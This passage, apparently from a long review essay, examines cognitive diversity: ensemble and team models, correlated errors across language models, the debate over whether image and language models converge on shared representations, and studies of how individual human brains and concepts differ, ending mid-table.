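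Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), also avoid copies. In their model, some of 20 possible skills can solve a given problem, and the fewer that can, the harder the problem is. Suppose both members of a two-person team have the same two skills, and each member has a 0.7 chance of success with a skill that can solve the problem. In a second team, each member has two skills that the other lacks, and the chance is 0.5. If only one of the 20 skills can solve the problem, the first team succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. If any of the 20 can solve it, the success rates are 99.2 and 93.8 per cent. In this example, ability matters more for easy problems and variety for hard ones.

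That does not hold for every kind of difficult problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, but less for hard technical problems. A difficult proof may require one person to have several skills, whereas a single suitable skill is enough to solve Geller and Misiurewicz's problems.

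All these results come from simplified models. After replicating Hong and Page's models, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. One assumption that matters especially for real groups is that Hong and Page's solvers all value solutions in the same way and always recognise an improvement. If solver 2 in the four-solution example mistakenly thought c was worse than b, the relay would stop at b. Hong and Page also leave out communication, and they warn that people who represent a problem very differently may not understand one another's solutions.

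The way people combine their work matters too. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare chains of people who each built on their predecessor's solution with groups whose members worked separately and then kept the group's best result. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. Keeping the best result also requires some way to recognise it. If the group can check solutions reliably, it needs only one good solution among a hundred, but if it votes, that solution would lose to the other 99.

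### How much variety do language models supply?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models from different companies share errors, so answers from five companies' models to the same question provide less evidence than five independent opinions. Many of the models it examined are modified versions of a few openly available families, such as Llama and Qwen, and common ancestry would make their errors more alike.

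We should expect models to agree on some wrong answers even without shared ancestry. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if the three were equally likely, and more often if one was a natural mistake. Errors in the answer key also increase the measured agreement, because good models will agree on the true answer and the test will mark them all wrong.

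Combining a model's answers with those of a weaker but more independent partner can reduce error more than combining them with another strong model's. If two models each have a squared error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their answers lowers the squared error only to 0.9. Averaging one model's answers with those of a partner that has a squared error of 2, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the model's, lowers it to 0.75. People might be useful partners for models on some tasks, since Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks made many of the same mistakes as one another but few of the same mistakes as people.

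Questions with no single right answer need a different test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In one example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into only two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example. They labelled each response by what it compared time to, and neither the labels nor several other analyses supported the claim of two clusters. They also criticised the 2025 study for comparing the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Against a stricter baseline, much of the apparent uniformity disappeared but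 some remained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy must come from training. Some of the uniformity may therefore reflect how people prompt the models, not a limit on what the models can produce. But more varied metaphors would not make the models' factual errors less alike, and an ensemble needs its members to make different errors.

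## Do different kinds of model converge as they become more capable?

Image models and language models have different designs, learn from different data and train towards different goals. If they still came to represent things alike, the explanation would have to lie outside the models, most obviously in the world they both learn about. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either will converge, as they improve, on the same statistical model of the world that produces both.

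The hypothesis is that capable models grow more alike, and that they do so because their representations come to reflect reality. Models could also grow alike because engineers build them in similar ways, so the proposed explanation needs separate evidence.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence:

- **More tasks leave fewer solutions.** Each new task or training example rules out some representations. Huang and Rajan's recurrent networks fit this idea, since harder tasks made their dynamics more alike.
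- **Larger models can find the shared solution.** If there is one best representation, small models may each miss it and settle for different approximations, while large models have room for it.
- **Training favours simple solutions.** A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but penalties on large weights, and gradient descent itself, steer it towards simple ones.

Theoretical work on simple networks suggests that how a model trains can matter more for convergence than how much data it has. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses linear networks, whose representations can converge perfectly even though most of the weight settings that minimise the loss do not produce matching representations. The match must therefore come from which of these settings training selects.

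Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of small networks, also without squashing functions, to compress and then reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent, the random start still influenced the result, and none of 48 pairs agreed closely on distances, however many examples they had. A penalty on large weights removed that influence, and agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples.

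### How one world could produce one geometry

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, set in an idealised world where events follow one another and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. The best such model gives each pair of observations a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

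PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

Suppose umbrellas appear at 5 per cent of all moments but at 50 per cent of moments close to rain. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. Since every event has one picture and one description, the frequencies are the same for pictures as for words. An image model and a language model would therefore both arrive at 2.3 for umbrellas and rain, and their numbers for every other pair would also match.

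Colour gives some support to this argument. Huh and colleagues worked out one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and another from language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

The proof does not apply when one kind of data lacks information that another contains. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They suggest that two models can then converge only as far as the information they share allows.

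### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. The researchers then compared image models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many picture–caption pairs appeared in both sets.

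Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that two models shared, on average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, the number used in later studies, chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

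### Correcting the scores for chance

More capable models are usually larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. Wide layers inflate CKA scores, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that depth can raise scores too. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 100.

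To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.2 becomes 0.375.

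Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of the whole arrangement also lost much of their trend. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, because two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

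### Can the correction hide a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that this correction can itself remove a trend. Nearest-neighbour overlap has the same chance level for every pair of layers, but CKA's depends on how many directions a layer's activity effectively varies in, so it is much higher for some layers than for others. A correction applied to the best score therefore tends to subtract the highest chance level anywhere in the two models, even if the best score came from other layers.

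Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and the highest chance level in any of its layers is 0.10. Its corrected score is 0.33. A larger model's best layer scores 0.50, but a different layer has a chance level of 0.30, so the corrected score is 0.29. If the best layer's own chance level is 0.10, correcting that layer alone gives 0.44. The larger model can therefore score lower or higher than the small one, depending on the order of the steps.

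Shi and colleagues checked how similarity to image models changes with model size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means similarity always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language-model family | CKA trend before correction | CKA trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

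The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the chance level. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the corrected trend had the same direction as before in all four families. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question.

Their explanation doesn't fully account for LLaMA-1. They had predicted that correcting each pair of layers *before* choosing the best would preserve the trend there, but the trend reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also contained only three sizes each, too few to establish any trend.

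They also tested the effect of clipping extreme activity values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues had done. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. With a simpler method that only rescales each pattern to a standard length, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. This is a problem for both sides, because even the neighbourhood trend, which survives the correction for chance, can depend on how the activity values are processed before any scores are calculated.

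### How fine is the agreement?

The test is rough, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of about a thousand pictures. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will pick those cars as neighbours of any other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. In a large collection, the models can make different but reasonable choices. An image model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make of car.

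The overlap between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two image models or two language models remained much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between image and language models stayed stable only when the researchers defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

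Shi and colleagues think the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours in a bigger collection are closer to the original item, which makes the test stricter. Their own measurements show how much the effect depends on the models. From the median rates they report, a collection ten times larger leaves the following share of the original overlap:

| Pair of models | Overlap that remains |
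|---|---|
| Pythia models that differ only in their seed | 98% |
| Different image models | 62% |
| An image model and a language model | 27% |
| Unrelated models | 10% |

For models of the same design and training data, agreement extends to fine detail. It becomes coarser as the models have less in common.

Some of the gap between image and language models exists because captions leave out information. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, longer captions increased agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two image models. Language models from different families represented the detail they didn't share with image models in very similar ways, so that detail wasn't just noise.

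When the researchers correlated distances between photographs in the same category, agreement between image and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between image models. For distances across the whole collection, it was only 51 to 58 per cent. Some of the disagreement must therefore concern how items from different categories relate to one another, so the division between shared categories and private details is not quite so neat.

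Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend reported by Huh and colleagues had continued, using 55 language models, many of them released after that study. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, recent models scored higher than older ones but didn't agree more with image models. The trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction. All the image models came from one family, so better image models might still raise the limit on agreement.

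### Which items are related, and how closely

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the debate had mixed up whether a similarity measure is local or global with whether it depends on exact distances. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on them, so a difference between their scores could come from either property.

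They therefore added a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all the items using the shortest possible total length of links, and the new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with capability even after correction for chance, much as nearest-neighbour overlap did.

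They then required the lengths of shared links to agree too. Under their most lenient setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent between models counted for 0.91 of a match. Under progressively stricter settings, it counted for 0.39 and then almost nothing. Tightening the rule was bound to lower the scores, but it also flattened their rise with capability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, much more than on the distances between them.

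The evidence supports the local half of that conclusion better than the global half. As Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared, so the new measure largely repeats the old one. The other shared links, which connect separate clusters, were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

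In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models might agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that all models learn roughly the same attributes for each item, such as "animal" or "furry", and represent the item by adding up one direction of activity for each attribute, but weight the attributes differently.

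In a simplified version, we calculate the similarity of two items by multiplying their weights on each attribute they share and adding up the products. Suppose every weight is between 0.8 and 1.2. If a dog and a wolf share three attributes, their similarity is at least 1.92. If a dog and a lizard share one attribute, their similarity is at most 1.44. Every model will therefore place the dog nearer the wolf than the lizard, but the dog-wolf similarity could be anything from 1.3 to 6.75 times the dog-lizard similarity.

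To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from image and language models, and these attributes often matched better across the two kinds of model than the raw activity did. Language models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as we would expect if some of their disagreement were noise from seeing too few examples. The evidence from attributes is less secure, because Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model extract different attributes from one training run to the next.

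Image and language models disagree about which pairs of items are further apart. A simpler explanation for their mismatch would be that they rank all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues proved that this can happen when two learners have different training goals, but allowing for any such stretching explained at most about a tenth of a per cent more of the mismatch in real models.

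### Untrained models that agree more than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the similarity between models comes from learning. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the models' internal activity just before they answered. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

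The figures are a good reason not to treat a high raw score as evidence of learning, but they are weaker evidence that training makes models less alike. Usama and Chang don't say which layers the two averages cover, and the choice matters. Elsewhere in their paper, CKA between trained models is 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, both above the figure for untrained models. But CKA is only 0.274 in layers after the point where a model's activity begins to predict whether it will answer correctly, and 0.000 in the first layer. The zero is odd because uncorrected CKA is normally positive even for unrelated patterns. Every problem may have ended with the same piece of text, which would leave nothing to compare in that layer. Including such a layer would lower the average for reasons unrelated to learning.

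The scores also aren't corrected for chance. With 800 problems, pure noise in layers of 3,000 units would give a CKA of about 0.79. Real activity varies in fewer directions than noise, so its chance level is probably lower, but only a shuffling test would show by how much. Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher in untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435, and chance would give less than 0.01.

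Untrained models probably have similar representations because they preserve similarities already present in the text. A random network responds similarly to similar inputs, so it will tend to place one arithmetic problem near another without having learned any arithmetic. Trained models have to reorganise these representations to answer questions, and could become less alike at first and then converge as they improve. The similarity between untrained models doesn't rule this out. The Platonic hypothesis is that trained models become more alike as they become more capable, so testing it requires comparing trained models of different ability.

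Usama and Chang compared easy and hard problems. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. They conclude that models agree most where their reasoning fails, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis. They suggest that a hard problem spreads a model's attention thinly over the whole text, which makes different models' activity more alike.

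This pattern held clearly in only two of the four subjects.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Truthfulness | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The simple average of these gaps is 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so part of the pooled gap may come from a different mix of subjects among the hard problems. Usama and Chang think mathematics is different because few correct methods exist, so models that succeed must work alike. This explanation would fit Huh and colleagues' first proposed cause, but Usama and Chang came up with it after seeing the result and say it needs an independent test.

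### Does agreement fix what the models represent?

Even perfect agreement between models would not establish what their activity represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the pattern means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and the animal has made no mistake. The animal has mistaken a horse for a dog only if some further fact makes the pattern mean "dog".

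Similarity scores can't show that two networks rely on the same features. Dujmović and colleagues found that even networks relying on a single pixel matched normal ones. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the features are the same.

Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. On their view, a state represents what it is supposed to help the system respond to, given how evolution or learning shaped it. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure is enough, so artificial networks could qualify. Researchers would then have to find out what later parts of a network do with a pattern and how the pattern contributes to success or error. Until they do, Landau and Keren argue, the evidence supports only the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.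 That claim is enough for most questions about cognitive diversity, which concern how similar two minds are, not whether either mirrors reality.

### One world, or shared data and designs?

The main rival explanation for convergence is that the models start with too much in common. Many learn from overlapping internet data, which Koepke and colleagues think is enough to explain agreement on broad categories. People also choose what to photograph and write about, so even separate datasets reflect the same human interests. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also make models more alike by often aiming for human-like systems and preferring designs that run well on available hardware.

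These explanations are hard to separate using the evidence in this dispute, because all 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues studied match an image transformer with a language transformer. Models can agree without being trained on exactly the same data. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which part of a network trained to recognise objects could work with part of another trained to recognise scenes. But both networks were convolutional and had learned from photographs.

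Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared more varied designs. They trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a movable block. The predictors themselves all had the same design, but each received its view of the scene from a different image model. The predictors that used image transformers had similar neighbourhoods or became more alike during training, although their image models had learned in quite different ways. The predictor that used a convolutional network, ResNet, remained dissimilar to the others.

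ResNet's predictor was also the weakest at most tasks, but the maze results suggest that lack of ability does not explain the difference. It succeeded in 76 per cent of maze trials, slightly more than three of the transformer-based predictors, which managed 72 to 74 per cent. Yet those three were much closer to the reference model. In this experiment, similar design predicted similar representations better than similar success did. The researchers tested only one convolutional network, though, so they could not separate the effect of its design from that of its size or earlier training.

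A stronger test would be to train models with very different designs on data that describes the same world but has no common source. If the models still converged as they improved, shared data and designs could not explain it. The opposite test would be to train models with the same design on data about different worlds. The Platonic hypothesis gives no reason to expect those models to converge.

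### Brains and other minds

If models converge because they represent the same reality, better models should also become more like brains. Huh and colleagues cite research going back to 2014 that links models' skill at recognising objects with their similarity to brain activity. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* predicts from the hypothesis that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle several kinds of data will all match brain recordings better.

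If AI models matched brain activity more closely as they became more capable, the trend would be hard to interpret. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that fitting a model with many features to brain recordings can inflate its score, and that the choice of measure can change which model looks most like the brain. *The Platonic Brain* (November 2026) studies models trained on electrical activity recorded from the scalp. It says that before treating a growing match between AI and brain activity as convergence, researchers need to know whether separately trained models of the brain recordings themselves grow more alike as they improve, which it describes as an open question. So it is not yet established that models become more like brains as they become more capable.

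If the full Platonic hypothesis held for minds in general, two minds that had learned enough about enough different things would represent the world alike, wherever they started and however they were wired. A lasting difference would mean that one had information the other lacked, or that at least one still had something to learn. Huh and colleagues limit the claim to systems that do many tasks well, so a mind devoted to one narrow skill could still represent the world differently. Creatures with different senses could as well. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as the tick's world of warmth or the bat's world of echoes.

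The evidence so far supports a weaker form of convergence, which leaves more room for variety. Two learners could agree that a wolf is more like a dog than a lizard is, yet differ over how much more, and over which of a hundred dogs are most alike. People also have similar brains, and they share much of their data because they talk to one another and go to similar schools. A match between their representations would not show, by itself, whether the world or these similarities caused it.

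## Do people's brains represent the world alike, and what plays the part of the random start?

Researchers can compare people's brains much as they compare networks. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into *voxels*, blocks a few millimetres wide that each contain many neurons. Researchers can treat the strength of each voxel's response to a picture or film scene like the state of a hidden unit.

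### Aligning one brain with another

The traditional way to compare two people's brains is to stretch both scans to fit a standard brain, then compare voxels in the same place. This works for large regions, but the fine pattern of activity within a region differs from person to person. Suppose one person has two voxels whose responses, relative to their average, are (5, 0) for a dog, (4, 3) for a wolf and (0, 5) for a lamp. In another person, the responses of the corresponding voxels are (0, 5), (−3, 4) and (−5, 0). The responses to each object differ in both voxels, but the distances between dog, wolf and lamp are the same in both people. Rotating the first person's patterns by 90 degrees gives the second person's.

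*Hyperalignment*, which Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe as a family of methods, looks for such rotations in real brains. In the standard version, everyone watches the same film, and each person's activity goes into a table B with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. The researchers then look for a rotation R for each person that minimises the total of

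‖BR − M‖

over all the people, where M is the average of everyone's rotated tables. They find it by aligning people one after another to the average so far. They then test the rotations on data that played no part in finding them.

A rotation doesn't change the distances between one person's patterns, so it can't create agreement between two people's geometries. The whole-brain version is less strict because it combines rotations from many small overlapping patches, which moves information between neighbouring places. The figures below are for this version.

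| Test | Matched by anatomy | Hyperaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a short film segment from other people's activity | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Correlation between people's distances among film moments | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Correlation between people's patterns of connections | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Chance performance on the first test is below 0.1 per cent. "Connections" here means how closely activity in one part of the brain rises and falls with activity in other parts.

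In another test, a program trained on other people's aligned brain activity recognised the still pictures a person was viewing at least as well as a program trained on that person's own brain activity. This was partly because a group supplies more data. Haxby and colleagues conclude that people share the information in a pattern of activity, while the place and responses of each voxel can vary. The small transformers that Theus and colleagues matched were similar, since rotating their internal activity revealed a match that was not apparent in the raw weights.

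But a correlation of 0.32 is far from a perfect match. Some of the shortfall comes from scanner noise and some from real differences between people, and we can't tell from this figure alone how much comes from each.

### Differences that survive alignment

Measuring the same people more than once can separate stable differences from noise. In *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014) scanned people on two days as they looked at pictures of objects, some unfamiliar and some personally meaningful. Using RSA, they computed a list of distances between pictures for each person on each day. In slides on this work, Charest (2018) defines an "individuation index" as the correlation between a person's own lists from the two days minus the correlation between different people's lists. Noise lowers both correlations, so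 a reliable gap between them must come from something specific to the person.

Charest and colleagues found that the geometry was stable and individual in both early visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. There it also predicted which objects people judged to be similar, but it predicted what was unique in a person's judgements only when the objects were personally meaningful. That points to experience as a source of the difference, because people have a history with their own belongings that others don't have.

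A follow-up, *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, looked at finer distinctions, between objects of the same kind. People rated how similar the objects looked, then did so again a week later. Their ratings correlated at 0.84 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.68 with the average of everyone else's. These figures allow a rough division of the variation in one person's ratings:

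- about 46 per cent is common to everyone (0.68 squared, treating the group average as free of noise)
- about 38 per cent is stable but personal (0.84 minus 0.46)
- about 16 per cent changes from week to week.

When people compare objects of the same kind, they differ from one another almost as much as they agree. A person's brain activity in two regions deep in the temporal lobe predicted their own ratings better than it predicted someone else's.

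Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, analysed brain scans of 43 people watching four films. For each pair of people, they used some of the films to find patterns of activity the two shared, and ranked these from strongest to weakest. They then measured how closely the pair's activity matched along each pattern during a film left out of the first step. At least 150 patterns carried more shared signal than expected by chance, which is evidence that people's brains converge on much more than a few coarse features.

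The same patterns also revealed individual differences. Pairs of people whose brain activity was unusually similar during one set of films tended to be unusually similar during another, and this held for more than a hundred patterns in every region examined. Different pairs stood out as similar in the strong patterns than in the weak ones. Pairs with more similar brain activity also gave more similar accounts of the films afterwards. In higher visual regions, but not in early visual cortex, this link with recall remained for the weaker patterns even after Han and Bonner removed the similarity that a simple voxel-by-voxel comparison would find.

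The result shows that fine individual differences are reliable but not that they are large. Some of these differences may have little to do with how people represent a film. Someone who is drowsy or restless in every session will match other people poorly each time and may also remember less. The adjustment for voxel-by-voxel similarity should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

### How many concepts of a finch are there?

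Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied people's judgements rather than brain scans. They asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians, for example by deciding whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch. Each person answered 36 such questions about one animal or one politician, then answered them all again. People gave the same answer both times 88 per cent of the time.

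The researchers then grouped people who had judged the same word by how similar their answers were. Their statistical method keeps the number of groups small, but adds another when the answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain. With about a hundred people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups contain only one person, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. In its basic form, the estimate is

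groups found + (groups of one)² / (2 × groups of two)

with a small correction for sample size. Ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, would give an estimate of about 14. A refined version of this formula put the number of variants in the population at up to 50 for a single word. The chance that two random people belong to the same group was between 14 and 70 per cent for animals, and between 13 and 33 per cent for politicians.

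People did not expect this. They usually guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody else gave the same answer.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether various adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and their answers showed similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Two people can therefore belong to different groups and still always agree on which animals are seals.

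The number of groups is uncertain. People gave both sets of answers in one session, so someone who made an arbitrary choice the first time may simply have remembered it, which would look like a stable difference in concepts. The paper's figures for agreement between people are also hard to interpret. Marti and colleagues report that agreement averaged 50 per cent and fell as low as 33 per cent for some words. But if a share p of people choose the first of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below a half. The 50 per cent may be on a scale that corrects for chance, in which case people agreed more than half the time.

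### Is one person's red another's?

All these comparisons assume that a given picture or word has the same place in everyone's mind. For colours, that means assuming an answer to the old puzzle of whether one person's experience of red might be the same as another person's experience of green.

The two exclusive-or networks show how much depends on the assumption. Their distances had a correlation of −0.79 when we compared them input by input. But if we didn't know which pattern belonged to which input, we could pair A's 00 and 11, which are far apart, with B's 01 and 10, and A's 01 and 10, which coincide, with B's 00 and 11. Every distance would then match, so the two networks would appear to have exactly the same structure, even though every input has a different place in it.

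Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, looked for the best match between people's colours without using the labels. They collected similarity judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly to red and green. From these they estimated the distances between colours for groups of 128 people. The matching method searches for a table Γ, whose entry Γᵢₖ says how strongly colour i in one group corresponds to colour k in the other. It tries to minimise

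Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D′ are the distances within each group. A good match pairs colours that have the same relations to all the other colours. This search has local minima of its own, so the researchers ran it 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the result with the lowest score. Only then did they check whether red had been paired with red.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly | Correct colour among the five best matches |
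|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The correlations are for one example of each comparison, and the matching rates are averages over 20.

The success within each type of vision is strong evidence of a common structure. If colours were evenly spaced around a circle, turning the circle would give an equally good match, so the method can find the right pairing only because the relations between colours are irregular. The failure between types is weaker evidence of a difference, because in the researchers' simulations, structures whose distances had a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance. Here the matching probably failed because colour-blind people place reds and greens close together.

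The results also compare groups rather than individuals. No participant gave more than 162 judgements, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 from each. Averages over 128 people can agree closely even if the people within each group differ, so the experiment doesn't show how much one person's colours differ from another's.

A match would also not prove that red *feels* the same to two people. The researchers note that a language model's judgements also matched those of people with typical vision, and they do not conclude that the model sees colours. The model's success suggests that text contains much of the structure, so people may agree partly because they talk about colours in the same way. *Comparing color qualia structures through a novel similarity task in young children* used a task that did not rely on verbal descriptions and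 found that young children's judgements resemble those of adults. But young children may already know the main colour words.

Brain recordings also suggest that individuals represent the world in similar ways. In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) used label-free matching to compare neural responses to natural scenes. They found common structure across individuals in the same visual areas, in both mice and humans. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels scanned 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows, and found that colour preferences are spread over the visual areas in a consistent way across people, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*. Bartels told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that the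 findings can't show how it feels to see red.

### The same result by different means

The physicist Richard Feynman described how he and the mathematician John Tukey counted seconds silently in different ways. Feynman, then a student, could read while he counted but could not talk, whereas Tukey could talk but not read. Feynman was speaking the numbers in his head, while Tukey was watching them go by on an imaginary tape. The story is only an illustration, because it rests on two people's descriptions of their own minds, but it shows how a second task can reveal a difference that the first does not, as an input of 0.5 and 0.5 did for networks A and B.

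Biologists call it *degeneracy* when different structures do the same job. The best-studied example is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that drives part of the stomach with a regular three-part rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. Each had three model neurons, chosen from several variants of each type, and seven synapses, each set to one of five or six strengths. About a fifth of the versions produced roughly the right rhythm. Around 450,000, or 2 per cent, produced rhythms within the range of real lobsters on every feature the researchers checked. Some of these produced nearly identical rhythms with very different synapses and neurons.

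This search, like Bland's survey of exclusive-or, shows which solutions exist but not which ones development reaches. Marder's laboratory later found that real animals do vary, and that the electrical currents in the same identified neuron can be two to four times as strong in one crab as in another. In *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues warmed the circuits of different crabs. The timing of the rhythm's parts was much the same in every animal at moderate temperatures but varied more between animals above 23°C. Like D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, the heat revealed differences between circuits that had seemed equivalent.

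The evidence therefore favours convergence or multiple solutions depending on the level of detail, and networks that differ only in their random start show a similar pattern.

| Level of detail | People and other animals | Networks with different random starts | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of connections | Very different circuits can produce one rhythm | Weights differ in nearly every run | Multiple solutions |
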